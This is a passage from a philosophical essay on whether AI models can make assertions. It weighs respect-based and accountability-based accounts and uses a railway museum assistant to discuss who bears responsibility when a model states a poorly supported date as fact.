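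The argument from respect is weakest where it moves from what people owe a model to the model's dispositions. A developer could train a model to give great weight to what users want to know, and someone could accept that it had this disposition while denying that anyone owed it anything. Almotahari would say that this disposition isn't respect, because real respect obliges others to return it. The conclusion then depends on a demanding definition of respect, and Almotahari accepts that the meaning of "assertion" is also partly a choice of terminology. Butlin and Viebahn's requirement is easier to apply, because we need only check whether the people a model deals with can hold it to account.

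If models can't assert, the knowledge norm doesn't apply to them, so a model that writes "It opened in 1847" breaks no rule of assertion, whether it assigns the claim a probability of 55% or 5%. This changes who is responsible for a mistake, but the wording matters just as much, because readers may still believe the claim, as participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study tended to.

Butlin and Viebahn suggest that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions, much as a company speaks through a spokesperson. Suppose a railway museum puts an assistant on its website under its own name, and the assistant tells a visitor that the station opened in 1847. On this view, the museum may have asserted the date and should take responsibility for it. If the visitor copies the date into a book, the visitor asserts it too. The case of a private conversation with a general assistant is less clear,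 because no person has adopted the answer. The developer still chose how to train the model and can measure how often the model's unhedged answers are wrong, so the developer bears some responsibility even if it asserted nothing.

A notice that the museum's assistant sometimes makes mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't warn visitors about this date in particular. Even with the notice, the museum has accepted a threshold for assertion of 0.55 or less on its visitors' behalf if it lets the assistant state as fact a claim the assistant considers 55% likely, whether or not the museum meant to choose a threshold.
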